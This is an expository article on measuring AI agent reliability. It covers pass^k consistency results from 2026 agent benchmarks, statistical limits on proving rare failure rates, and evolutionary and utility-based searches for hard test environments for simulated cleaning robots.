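τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the right state and gives the customer the required information. In the original results, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop's tasks, but its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. Yao and colleagues rightly took this as a sign of inconsistency. The model must also have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others, because a 61% chance on every task would have given a pass^8 of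 only 2%.

### How repeatable agents are in 2026

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong expected answers. They turned off the random choice of words where they could, but outcomes still varied from run to run, which they attribute to causes such as rounding differences on busy servers.

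One measure of outcome consistency gives each task a score of (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the fraction of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. Consistency was low for all the models tested. A broader reliability score, which also covers robustness to changed conditions and how well an agent predicts its own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

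An agent that fails every time gets the maximum consistency score, so a high score does not imply success. The score also overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few runs. With five runs, an agent that succeeded or failed at random with equal probability would average 0.2 instead of 0.

More runs show more clearly how reliable an agent is. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each attempt started from a fresh copy of the company's records, and the agent passed only if it made exactly the required changes.

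| Model | Success on a single attempt | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed only sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

(The table gives plain counts because the published pass^20 figures do not seem comparable. The one for Claude Opus 5 matches the share of tasks it passed all 20 times, while the other models' figures come from the shortcut that reads too high.)

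GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate on a single attempt, but Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it passed on every run, and far more that it failed on every run. One run is enough to discover a failure that always happens, but if an agent passes a task nine times in ten, three runs will miss the failure 73% of the time. On this evidence, Kimi-K3 would take many more runs to test than Astra.

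The newest models may therefore be more repeatable than the trend Rabanser and colleagues describe would suggest. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* also found more consistent results with a stronger model. Replacing the model Luna with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once in three passes by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some passes and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

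That improvement does not seem to hold for every kind of work, since Li and colleagues found GPT-5.6 Sol inconsistent on 358 of their 507 tasks. Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts. An agent with a 97% chance of success on each attempt will usually pass all of three attempts, but it will fail at least once in 20 attempts nearly half the time. Li and colleagues' simulated customers also worded their replies differently from one attempt to the next.

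Other failures recur no matter how often the agent tries. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of these tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

Agents can also vary in how they do a job. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, collected 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order, but 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. A test that checked only which tools an agent used could therefore miss a change in an input, such as the amount of a refund. Rabanser and colleagues found that the order of actions varied more than the choice of actions, perhaps because their tasks could be completed in more ways.

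### More runs or more environments

If the cleaning robot passes 299 times in one furnished office, the 1% bound applies only to that office. A reflex robot repeats itself exactly, so the 298 runs after the first would add nothing. To learn how the robot performs in offices generally, the tester has to try it in more offices.

Milletarì and Kundu give the exact trade-off. Suppose a tester runs an agent *N* times on each of *M* tasks drawn at random from a large population. The variance of the average success rate, as an estimate for the whole population, is

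(V + W/N) / M

Here *V* measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and *W* measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces the contributions of both *V* and *W*, whereas adding runs per task reduces only the *W*/*N* term.

In their simulated example, the tasks' success rates lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. Twenty runs on each of 20 tasks gave an average of 48%, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives 2.5 points, which understates the error by a factor of nearly three. By the formula, even unlimited runs on 20 such tasks would leave a standard error of about 6.5 points. One run on each of 400 such tasks would reduce it to 2.5 points.

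A tester who wants to estimate an average should usually use additional runs to test new environments rather than repeat old ones. Repeats are still necessary for measuring pass^k, because one run per task cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks from one that has a 10% chance of failing each task.

The choice of environments matters as much as their number. A series of passes bounds the failure rate in real use if the tester draws each environment at random, in proportion to how often it occurs in that use. These proportions are called the operational profile, and a bound obtained under one profile does not apply to another.

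Suppose the robot fails in 0.1% of ordinary offices and 20% of crowded ones. If 1% of its customers' offices are crowded, it fails in about 0.3% of them overall. If half are crowded, the same robot fails in about 10%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They noted that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to use a figure measured at one site to predict reliability at another.

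Benchmarks for language-model agents seldom come from an operational profile. Li and colleagues wrote their tasks from templates of common business situations, and their simulated customers stay cooperative and don't change their minds. Claude Opus 5's 66.5% success rate applies to those tasks and customers. More attempts would make the estimate more precise but not more representative. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical certificates for agents, warns that such certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test, including that the evidence transfers to a new setting.

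### Why hard cases do not give a failure rate

A search for hard cases deliberately departs from the operational profile. It can show that a particular failure is possible, and often how to reproduce it, but not how often the robot will fail in use. If a search algorithm tries 1,000 offices and the robot fails in 300 of them, the robot's failure rate is not 30%, because the algorithm kept moving towards offices where the robot did badly. A search that finds no failures doesn't justify the bound for 1,000 passes either, since the algorithm may have concentrated on an unimportant part of the search space.

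Importance sampling tries to get a failure rate out of tests that favour hard cases. The tester draws situations at random but makes the difficult ones more common than they are in real use. Each failure then counts with a weight:

weight = probability of the situation in real use / probability of the situation in the test

For the robot, 1% of customers' offices are crowded. If the tester makes half of 1,000 test offices crowded, a failure in a crowded office gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a failure in an ordinary one gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the robot fails in 100 crowded offices and no ordinary ones, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.2%. Plain sampling would have produced about ten crowded offices and perhaps two failures in them, too few for a useful estimate of how often the robot fails in crowded offices.

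The method is weak where the tester expected no trouble. One failure in an ordinary office would nearly double the estimate to 0.4%, while the true rate in this example is 0.3%. If the tester had left out ordinary offices, the estimate would not have included any of their failures, however many runs it used.

The tester must also know both probabilities. The probability that a situation occurs in use comes from the operational profile, which for a new agent may be little more than a guess. An evolutionary search does not normally provide the probability that the situation is chosen as a test, because each new test case depends on the results of earlier ones. Importance sampling can therefore measure rare failures with fewer runs, but only if the tester already knows how rare the situations are.

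### Failures too rare to measure

The business agents above fail so often that a few dozen runs will reveal the problem. Far more testing is needed when a single failure could kill someone. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, on average, before failing. A tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if running 10,000 copies at once.

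They made an exception for systems that act rarely but run quickly. If a program receives one input a month in real use and a test takes a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 16 days. Few agents fit that description, because a language-model agent may need many minutes for one task.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a successful test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the system runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another *t* hours is one half. An observer who has seen a thousand hours without failure can therefore give even odds on the next thousand, but has far too little evidence for a claim about the next million.

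In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and 80% power, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

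Their figures for less serious events are much lower. The cars would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to show that they match the human rates. A company can also collect miles after release, as Waymo has done on a large scale.

One objection is that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if nobody knew anything about it beyond its mileage. In a 2025 discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list argues that nobody would build such a car without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence.

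This is fair, but the earlier confidence also needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method had succeeded in all ten of its projects, an observer with no prior opinion should give the eleventh an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%. That is far too weak to support a one-in-a-billion claim, even if the new product closely resembles the old ones. Mathematical proofs can add confidence, but only about what the formal model includes, as with the nuclear-inspection robot.

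These limits apply equally to conventional software, which was the subject of both 1993 papers. Nobody can show by testing alone that an ordinary flight-control program meets a one-in-a-billion requirement, and its test results depend on the operational profile just as an agent's do. Agents take more testing because an intermittent failure may not show until after dozens of runs on the same input, while a deterministic conventional program needs only one run per input.

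Changes can also disrupt an agent more than a conventional program. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that repairing a fault may introduce a new one, so the repaired program has to run for a long time before engineers can have the same confidence in it again. In conventional software, they can sometimes show that a repair affects only one part of the program. Replacing an agent's language model or rewording its instructions could alter its behaviour in any situation. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models still performed worse when the same request was reworded. After such a change, the cautious course is to restart the count of passes from zero.

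## Evolving difficult environments for a cleaning robot

From 2008, Cu Duy Nguyen and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to rearrange the surroundings of a simulated cleaning robot until the robot ran into things. Most earlier tools for testing agents only helped people write tests by hand or watch the messages that agents sent. Winikoff and Cranefield later doubted that evolving hard test cases would help much with so many paths to test.

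### Testing tools of the 2000s

Programmers often test a component by connecting it to a mock, a simple stand-in that gives prepared responses. Roberta Coelho and colleagues applied this idea to agents in 2006. For example, a mock buyer might ask a bookselling agent for an offer, and the test passes if the seller replies with one. SUnit, a framework by Tiryaki and colleagues, works in much the same way. In *Ontology-based Test Generation for MultiAgent Systems* (2008), Nguyen, Perini and Tonella explain that both build on JUnit, a widely used tool for testing Java programs, and compare an agent's replies with expected ones. In Coelho's approach, testers had to write a mock agent by hand for every role. In *JAT* (2007), Coelho, Cirilo and colleagues presented a framework for building and running whole test scenarios. They noted that agents' autonomy and the unpredictable timing of messages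 made the outcomes partly non-deterministic.

Other tools monitored groups of agents. ACLAnalyser intercepts every message between agents on the JADE platform, stores it in a database and draws a graph of which agents communicate. Developers can use the graph to spot two agents that should communicate but never do. Rodrigues and colleagues proposed checking agents against the norms of the system they join, which define what it permits, requires or forbids. A "Report Agent" observes messages and events during the test and produces an analysis afterwards.

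Nguyen reviewed this work in the Trento thesis and noted that it left open how to generate inputs for an agent whose surroundings keep changing and how to judge an agent that has its own goals. A monitor can report a forbidden message or a price outside the allowed range, but only in situations that somebody has set up. It also misses poor behaviour that breaks no rule, such as cleaning very slowly or passing within a centimetre of every chair. A yes-or-no verdict also gives an automatic search too little information, because every test gets the same result until the first violation occurs, so the algorithm cannot identify which tests came close.

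The input problem was fairly tractable for agents that mainly exchange messages. Such agents often share an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the messages they can exchange and the values allowed in them. If a price must lie between 0 and 2,000, a program can read that range from the ontology and test −1 and 2,001 as well as valid prices. Nguyen used this method on BibFinder, a program that collects and shares bibliographic references. In an hour, the method ran nearly 1,300 tests and exposed six faults, whereas 14 hand-written tests exposed four. On a simpler book-trading system, 434 generated tests found no more faults than 12 hand-written ones.

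### Planted faults as a guide

The group's first evolutionary method also dealt with messages. *Constraint-based Evolutionary Testing of Autonomous Distributed Systems* (Nguyen, Perini and Tonella, 2008) calls it "evolutionary-mutation". The tester makes many copies of the agent program and plants one small fault in each, for example by changing the condition of an "if" statement. A test detects a fault if it produces a different output on the faulty copy than on the original. The fitness of a test is its mutation score, the share of the planted faults that it detects. The algorithm combines and alters the fittest tests to make new ones, on the assumption that tests that catch many planted faults will also catch real ones. *eCAT* (Nguyen, Perini and Tonella, 2008) describes a tool that can keep generating and running such tests without supervision.

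Nguyen tried the method on an earlier version of BibFinder, using 178 faulty copies, and compared it with three less demanding ways of testing. Together, the four methods found seven real bugs.

| Method | Real bugs found, out of 7 | Minutes per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages | 2 | 0.1 |
| 12 tests derived from the agent's goals | 4 | 0.13 |
| The same tests plus 3 to execute every statement in the main packages | 5 | 0.16 |
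| Evolution guided by planted faults | 6 | 3.9 |

The evolutionary search looks best here partly because it started from the hand-made tests, which accounted for five of its six bugs. Evolution found the sixth, a crash when someone added a malformed reference, after 18 cycles, or about 70 minutes. Random messages also found one bug that no other method did, in under two minutes. The published plots compare the methods over 18 cycles each, which is 1.8 minutes of random testing, so they don't show what random messages would have found in 70 minutes.

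Evolutionary search did worse in a second trial. Three doctoral students inserted 15 realistic bugs, each in a separate copy of BibFinder. The less demanding methods found 11, and Nguyen ran the evolutionary search on the remaining four, but it found none. All four were in the part of the program that scans folders for new references. Recombining messages could not expose them because they depended on the agent's environment, and no test changed the contents of a folder.

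This fitness function is also hard to transfer to a more autonomous agent, because it treats any difference in output as a sign that a test has detected the planted fault. This is reasonable for BibFinder, whose agents only reacted to requests, but a robot that picks its destinations at random can behave differently on two runs of the same code. The assumption about real faults was also largely untested. Nguyen had to plant general Java faults because nobody had worked out a set specific to agents. Eight years later, in *Mutation for Multi-Agent Systems*, a thesis on planting faults in agent programs, Huang (2016) still found a lack of adequate techniques for evaluating how well tests of such systems detect faults.

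### From vague wishes to thresholds

Nguyen derived the cleaning robot's measure of success from the people who would rely on the robot. The thesis compares testing an agent to recruiting an employee. An employer cannot list every correct action in advance, but can set a trial period and decide what standard the candidate must meet.

The example is a building manager who wants a robot to keep an airport clean without supervision. The manager would like it to be robust and efficient. Requirements engineers call such wishes soft goals, because there is no clear-cut test of whether someone has achieved them. A tester can make them measurable in three steps:

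1. Break the soft goal into more specific ones. Robustness, for instance, includes keeping the battery charged and avoiding obstacles.
2. Choose a quantity to measure for each, known as a quality function. For the battery this could be the remaining charge, and for obstacles the distance to the nearest one.
3. Set an acceptance threshold. The robot fails if its charge drops below 10%, say, or if it comes within a certain distance of an obstacle. For efficiency, the manager might require it to bring 10 kg of waste to the bins every hour.

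These thresholds work as a soft oracle. The robot may take any route, and a different one on each run, as long as the measurements stay within bounds. The quality functions also guide the search before a failure occurs, since a robot that passes 6 cm from a chair has come closer to failing than one that passes at 60 cm.

The oracle still depends on good measurements and thresholds, and Nguyen acknowledges that turning a soft goal into a number is "tricky" and depends on domain expertise. A threshold that is sensible in most environments can be impossible to meet in others. If an area produces only 5 kg of waste an hour, even a perfect robot will miss the 10 kg target. An automatic search is likely to find such environments because they look like the hardest tests. Nguyen guarded against one version of this problem by assigning the worst possible fitness to tests in which obstacles completely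 enclose the robot and it shuts down safely, which steers the search elsewhere.

### How an environment evolves

In the thesis experiments, the robot worked in a simulated square area with waste, obstacles, bins and charging stations. It had to explore the area, carry waste to the nearest bin, recharge when necessary and avoid obstacles. Several of these goals could be active at once.

The algorithm needs a way to write an environment down so that it can alter it. Nguyen laid a grid over the area for each kind of object and put a 1 in every cell that contained one and a 0 in the rest. The waste grid had 12 × 12 cells, the obstacle grid 8 × 8, and the grids for bins and charging stations 2 × 2 each. That makes 216 cells and 2²¹⁶, or about 10⁶⁵, possible environments. (The group's later experiments used a list of the objects' coordinates instead.)

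The robot chose its destinations at random while exploring, so it might graze an obstacle on one run and stay well clear on the next. Nguyen found that 40 to 60 seconds gave it time to visit every cell several times. In a pilot study with many repeats, a test's mean fitness stabilized after an average of 4.6 runs, so each test consisted of five runs. That may be enough to rank environments roughly, but not to measure a failure rate.

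During the runs, the simulator keeps recording the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle. From all these distances, *D*, it calculates the fitness *f*, and the search tries to make this as low as possible. With the settings Nguyen chose, the formulas are:

f = min(D) + Q₁/3 + Q₃/3, if min(D) is above 0.05

f = min(D) − 0.05, if min(D) is 0.05 or less

The closest approach is min(D). A quarter of the measured distances fall below Q₁, the lower quartile, and three quarters fall below Q₃, the upper quartile. The threshold of 0.05 is the smallest acceptable distance, in the simulation's units.

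Suppose the closest approach in one environment is 0.08 and the quartiles are 0.12 and 0.30. The fitness is 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.22. Another environment has the same closest approach but quartiles of 0.09 and 0.12, which gives 0.15. The second environment counts as harder because the robot spent more of its time near obstacles. Once the robot crosses the threshold, only the closest approach affects the fitness. A distance of 0.03 gives −0.02, and a collision gives −0.05, the lowest possible value.

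The weights in this formula are debatable. Nguyen writes that the quartiles' weights "must be close to 0" because the closest approach is more important, but sets both to a third. In the first environment, the quartiles contribute 0.14 of the 0.22. With these weights, the search can rank an area where the robot is always fairly near something above one where it comes closer, but only once.

The last step is to generate new environments with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The algorithm starts with a population of environments, which may be random or written by testers. It crosses two of the fittest to produce a new environment, which might have the obstacles of one parent and the waste of the other. It sometimes mutates this environment by moving an object. The new environment joins the population, the robot runs in it, and the cycle repeats until the fitness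 stops improving.

### Evolution against random placement

The obvious alternative is to scatter the objects at random and run the robot. Nguyen compared the two, giving each the same number of tests. Evolution ran for 60, 90 and 120 generations, with one new environment per generation, and random placement got 60, 90 and 120 environments. (This leaves out the initial population, which seems to have given evolution a few extra tests.)

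The robot had two faults. When it needed to recharge, it headed for a charging station and ignored obstacles on the way. It could also come too close to an obstacle before it needed to recharge. In this experiment, evolutionary search and random placement both revealed both faults, because coming too close already counted as a failure. Evolution found worse examples of them, since all three evolutionary searches produced a collision and none of the random ones did.

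For the second experiment, Nguyen made the recharging fault harder to trigger. Recharging now took priority over obstacle avoidance only when the battery fell below 5%, rather than at 20%. The robot could now also plan the shortest route around obstacles. Nguyen fixed the positions of six obstacles, two bins and two charging stations, so the algorithm could move only the waste. Three of the obstacles formed a trap in one corner with a single way in and out.

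This time, only evolution found the recharging fault. It did so in all three of its runs, which lasted 90, 120 and 200 generations. Random placement found only the easier fault in its three runs, which covered 410 environments in total.

That is the best evidence in the thesis for evolving environments, since the two methods had nearly equal budgets and random placement missed the fault. But there were only six runs. If the methods were equally good and three of the six runs found the fault, the chance that all three would be evolutionary ones is one in 20. Nguyen also built the trap and adjusted the battery level knowing what the fault was. The experiment shows that evolution can find a rare fault that random placement misses, but not how often real agents have such faults.

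### Two objectives at once

The manager in Nguyen's example wants a robot that is both robust and efficient, and an environment can be hard in one respect and easy in the other. The thesis left this for future work. In later experiments, Nguyen and colleagues gave the search two fitness functions, both of which it had to make as small as possible:

f₁ = 1 / power consumed

f₂ = 1 / obstacles encountered

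Small values therefore mean that the robot used a lot of power or encountered many obstacles. Suppose it uses 50 units of power and encounters 4 obstacles in environment A, while in B it uses 40 units and encounters 10. Neither environment is harder overall, because the robot uses more power in A but encounters more obstacles in B. In environment C, it uses 40 units and encounters 4 obstacles. A and B are both harder than C, because each is at least as bad for the robot on both measures and worse on one.

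In optimisation terms, A and B each dominate C, and an environment that no other dominates is Pareto-optimal. Adding the two scores with weights would be simpler, but the tester would have to decide in advance how many units of power are worth one collision. A search for Pareto-optimal environments can return a range of hard cases, and the tester can make that decision later.

The group used an algorithm called NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, had designed for optimisation problems of any kind. With a population of 30, one generation works like this:

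1. Breed 30 new environments from the current 30 by crossover and mutation, run the robot in them, and put all 60 together.
2. Collect the environments that no other in the pool dominates. They form the first front. Set them aside, find the undominated ones among the rest to form the second front, and continue until every environment belongs to a front.
3. Fill the next population one front at a time, starting with the first, until a front no longer fits.
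4. From that front, take the environments that are least like their neighbours in their scores, until there are 30 again.

The algorithm merges parents and offspring before choosing, so a good environment is not lost just because its offspring are worse. The fourth step uses the crowding distance. For each fitness function, the algorithm sorts the front by score, takes the gap between an environment's two neighbours, and divides it by the range of that function. The sum of these scaled gaps is the environment's crowding distance. Environments at the extremes get an infinite distance, so the hardest one for the battery and the hardest one for obstacle avoidance are chosen first. Without this step, the population could fill up with near-copies of one difficult room.

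Taking the reciprocals doesn't change the fronts, since they depend only on which of two scores is smaller, but it does affect crowding. Going from one obstacle to two reduces f₂ by 0.5, while going from ten to eleven reduces it by only 0.009, so environments with many collisions have f₂ scores that are closer together than those with few.

### A collision that needs a nearly empty battery

Nguyen and colleagues tested two simulated robots with this method. One knew the whole area from the start, and the other had to explore it. The population was 30 and the search ran for up to 100 generations. Each test of the exploring robot consisted of five 45-second runs.

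A full search for the exploring robot therefore needs

30 × 100 × 5 × 45 seconds = 675,000 seconds

of simulated running, or 187.5 hours. That is nearly eight days if the simulation runs in real time on one computer, and about a day and a half if the five runs take place in parallel. The sorting is negligible by comparison. Even if the algorithm compares every pair in a pool of 60, there are only 1,770 pairs, while each new environment costs almost four minutes of simulation. Simulation time is what limits the method, and it would be a more serious limit for an agent that needed an hour for each task.

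The benchmark was another version of the recharging fault. When the battery fell below 3%, the goal of recharging suppressed the goal of avoiding obstacles. The robot then headed for a charging station and hit whatever was in the way.

This fault appears only if the environment makes the robot use nearly all its charge and an obstacle then lies between it and the charging station. Scattered waste drains the battery, but this is harmless if the routes are clear. The robot can also steer around obstacles while it has plenty of charge, so a tester who checked the two goals separately could easily conclude that both worked.

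The group compared a search on power alone, a search on obstacles alone and a search on both. The search on power alone caused few collisions, as one would expect, since its score does not favour obstacles on the route. The search on both objectives eventually matched the search on obstacles alone and reached a higher maximum.

Adding power as a second objective gave a modest advantage over searching on obstacles alone. This comparison is more informative than the one with power alone, which is a weak baseline for finding collisions because it never counts them. A plausible reason for the advantage is that the two-objective search may keep an environment that drains the battery without causing a collision, and later cross it with one whose obstacles are in the right place to cause one. The obstacle search gives the first environment no credit.

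A higher maximum is also weak evidence by itself. Each fitness value is an average of five runs whose results vary, and the largest of about 3,000 such averages is usually high partly by luck. Running the robot many more times in the highest-scoring environments would show how much of the difference remained, but not how often the robot would collide in ordinary use.

The choice of benchmark raises a larger doubt about whether the search would find unknown faults. People watching the simulated robot had already noticed the recharging fault, and the two fitness functions measure what it depends on, power and obstacles. Both functions follow naturally from the manager's wish for efficiency and robustness, but someone looking for an unknown fault would not know which quantities to measure. If the robot had a fault that appeared only when it met a second robot, neither function would have led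 the search towards it, and the encoding did not include a second robot.

The simulation was also very simple, with a flat square, a few kinds of object and a robot written for the purpose. It made thousands of tests practical, and collisions in it did no damage. Only tests on a physical robot could show whether the environments found in simulation would be difficult for it too.

A natural response to the doubt about fitness functions is to use more of them. Kalboussi et al. (2013), in *Preference-Based Many-objective Evolutionary Testing Generates Harder Test Cases for Autonomous Agents*, increased the number of objectives from two to seven and reported harder test cases than Nguyen's method produced. More objectives cover more kinds of bad behaviour, but they make it harder to rank environments. If the scores on different objectives are unrelated, the probability that one random environment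 dominates another is one in four with two objectives and one in 128 with seven. In a pool of 60, about five environments would be undominated with two objectives, but well over half would be with seven, so sorting them into fronts would hardly narrow the choice.

Kalboussi and colleagues therefore let the tester state a preference for some aspects over others during the search. With suitable preferences, the seven-objective search includes Nguyen's as a special case. The tester still has to write the seven functions and decide which matter most.

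## Scoring an agent with a utility measure to find its worst cases

The simplest way to handle several objectives is to weight their scores and add them up. Silveira and colleagues did this in Thestes, a program that searches for environments in which another agent performs badly. The agent's designer supplies points for each kind of step and a weight for each goal. Thestes runs the agent in many environments, totals the points and returns the environments with the worst results, with a record of what the agent did in each. It uses only what the agent perceived and did, so in principle it can test any kind of agent.

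### From single steps to one number

Silveira and colleagues divide a history into *K* episodes, each made up of one perception and the action that follows it. For each goal *m*, the designer's rules give every episode a score eₘ. The score of the whole history on that goal is the sum

Eₘ = eₘ(1) + eₘ(2) + … + eₘ(K)

and the agent's performance on the goal is the average over *N* histories:

fₘ = (total of Eₘ over all N histories) / N

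Since Thestes looks for bad performance, it reverses the sign. The agent's inadequacy on goal *m* is −fₘ, and the utility is a weighted sum of the inadequacies, with no negative weights:

U = w₁ × (−f₁) + w₂ × (−f₂) + …

"Utility" here means usefulness to the tester, so a high U is bad news for the agent's designer.

The test agents were cleaning robots with two goals, to clean the floor and to save energy. The last column of the table shows what each step adds to U when both weights are 0.5.

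| What the robot does | Energy score | Cleaning score | Added to U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuums a dirty square | −1 | +2 | −0.5 |
| Stays idle on a clean square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves off a clean square | −2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Vacuums a clean square | −1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Stays idle on a dirty square | 0 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Moves off a dirty square | −2 | −1 | +1.5 |

In one published run, the robot makes three moves over clean squares, vacuums a dirty square and moves on. Its energy scores are −2, −2, −2, −1 and −2, for a total of −9, and its cleaning scores are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 6. The inadequacies are therefore 9 and −6, and U = 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 6 = 1.5.

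### The worst rooms for two cleaners

Silveira and colleagues tested two robots that could perceive only the square beneath them. One was the simple reflex cleaner, which moves at random whenever its square is clean. The other remembers where it has been and prefers neighbouring squares it has not visited.

Each test room had 5×5 squares, and rooms differed only in which squares were dirty. A genetic algorithm kept a population of 10 rooms for 30 generations, always retaining the worst room found so far, so it tested about 300 of the 33.6 million possible rooms. The robot had 25 steps in each room, and Thestes averaged five simulations for each room.

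The worst room for the reflex cleaner had a utility of

0.5 × 53.0 − 0.5 × 22.0 = 15.5

and the worst room for the cleaner with a memory had

0.5 × 49.2 − 0.5 × 25.8 = 11.7

The arithmetic is right, but the scoring table alone cannot produce an energy figure of 53.0. Each step uses at most two energy points, so 25 steps use at most 50. Silveira and colleagues note that the utility also includes the dirt left at the end. The master's dissertation behind the paper, Silveira (2013), *Uma abordagem fundamentada em agentes racionais para o teste de agentes racionais*, describes this as a bonus equal to the number of squares left dirty.

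The published figures fit a slightly different rule, which adds half a point to each goal's inadequacy for each square left dirty. The robot left 10 of the room's 12 dirty squares, so it vacuumed two and spent the other 23 steps moving. The table gives inadequacies of 48 for energy and −27 for cleaning, and adding five to each gives the published 53 and −22. After weighting, each square left dirty adds half a point to U.

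This also seems to explain a discrepancy in the paper. Silveira and colleagues print a sample history with inadequacies of 49.0 and −26.0 and state its utility as 15.5, but those figures give 11.5. By the table, a single run with one vacuuming and 24 moves would score 49 and −26, whereas the 15.5 is probably the average of all five runs, with the leftover dirt included.

The room is a sensible hard case. The robot starts in the top left corner, and the dirt is mostly on the right and at the bottom, with none in the left column, so a robot that wanders at random takes a long time to reach it. But the designer of a two-rule program could have predicted this, and Silveira and colleagues say the results were as they expected.

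The experiment is weak evidence that the search itself helps. Nguyen compared evolved environments with random ones, but neither the paper nor the dissertation includes the obvious alternative of scoring 300 random rooms. The worst rooms for the two robots appeared in generations 14 and 15, and later generations produced none worse. Silveira acknowledges that the experiments are not enough to prove the approach's value and that it still needs testing on other tasks and kinds of agents.

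### A robot that does nothing

A scoring rule can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. By the table, a robot that sits idle on a dirty square for all 25 steps uses no energy and loses 25 cleaning points, so U = 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. This is slightly worse than the reflex cleaner, which scores 10.5 in its worst room by the same table. The idle robot only looks better when compared with the reflex cleaner's other score of 15.5, which also includes leftover dirt.

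The idle robot does much better if it starts on a clean square, because the table then gives it zero at every step. The reflex cleaner's worst room has a clean starting square. An idle robot there would score 6, half a point for each of the 12 dirty squares it leaves. The reflex cleaner scores 15.5, which is worse, even though it vacuums two squares. Counting a full point for each leftover square, as the dissertation describes, would raise the scores to 12 and 20.5 but keep the same order.

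| Robot, in the reflex cleaner's worst room | By the table alone | With half a point per square left dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex cleaner, average of five runs | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| Idle robot on the clean starting square | 0 | 6 |
| Idle robot placed on a dirty square | 12.5 | 18.5 |

The reason is that every move off a clean square adds half a point to U. Vacuuming a dirty square lowers U by one point, half for the action and half for the dirt removed, which offsets only two moves. To beat a robot that never moved, the reflex cleaner would have had to vacuum nine of the 12 dirty squares in its 25 steps.

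If the measure had not counted leftover dirt, it would have misled the search. The reflex cleaner always vacuums dirt and always moves off clean squares, so by the table its utility is 12.5 minus the number of squares it vacuums. The search would therefore pick a spotless room as the cleaner's worst case, because it scores 12.5 there, the same score the idle robot gets for ignoring the dirt beneath it.

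Searching for the worst case gives some protection against a bad measure. If Thestes tested the idle robot, it would look for rooms with a dirty starting square and as much other dirt as possible. In a completely dirty room, the idle robot scores 25, which would alert any designer. But this works only because the idle robot scores badly in some rooms, and if the measure rewarded idleness in every room, no search would reveal the problem.

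### Choosing the weights

Silveira tested two more cleaning robots. One picks its actions at random, whether or not there is dirt beneath it. The other sees the whole floor and heads for the nearest dirty square. The table shows all four robots' inadequacies in the worst rooms the genetic algorithm found for them, both with energy and cleaning weighted equally in the utility and with weights of 0.6 for energy and 0.4 for cleaning.

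| Cleaner | Energy inadequacy | Cleaning inadequacy | U, equal weights | U, energy weighted 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 33.4 | 1.8 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| Simple reflex | 53.0 | −22.0 | 15.5 | 23.0 |
| With memory | 49.2 | −25.8 | 11.7 | 19.2 |
| Sees the whole floor | 43.4 | −31.6 | 5.9 | 13.4 |

At equal weights, the robot that acts at random is the worst, as one would hope. Once energy has a weight above about 0.55, it looks better than the reflex cleaner, because it moves less. (This only rescores the rooms that Thestes found at equal weights. With other weights, the search would probably have found different rooms.)

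Equal weights are not neutral either. If the designer had doubled the energy points, to four for a move and two for vacuuming, the robots would behave exactly as before, but energy would count for twice as much. A weight has meaning only relative to the scale of the points. How many energy points a clean square is worth depends on the owner's electricity bill, how often the robot can recharge and how much the owner minds dirt, not on anything in the robot's behaviour.

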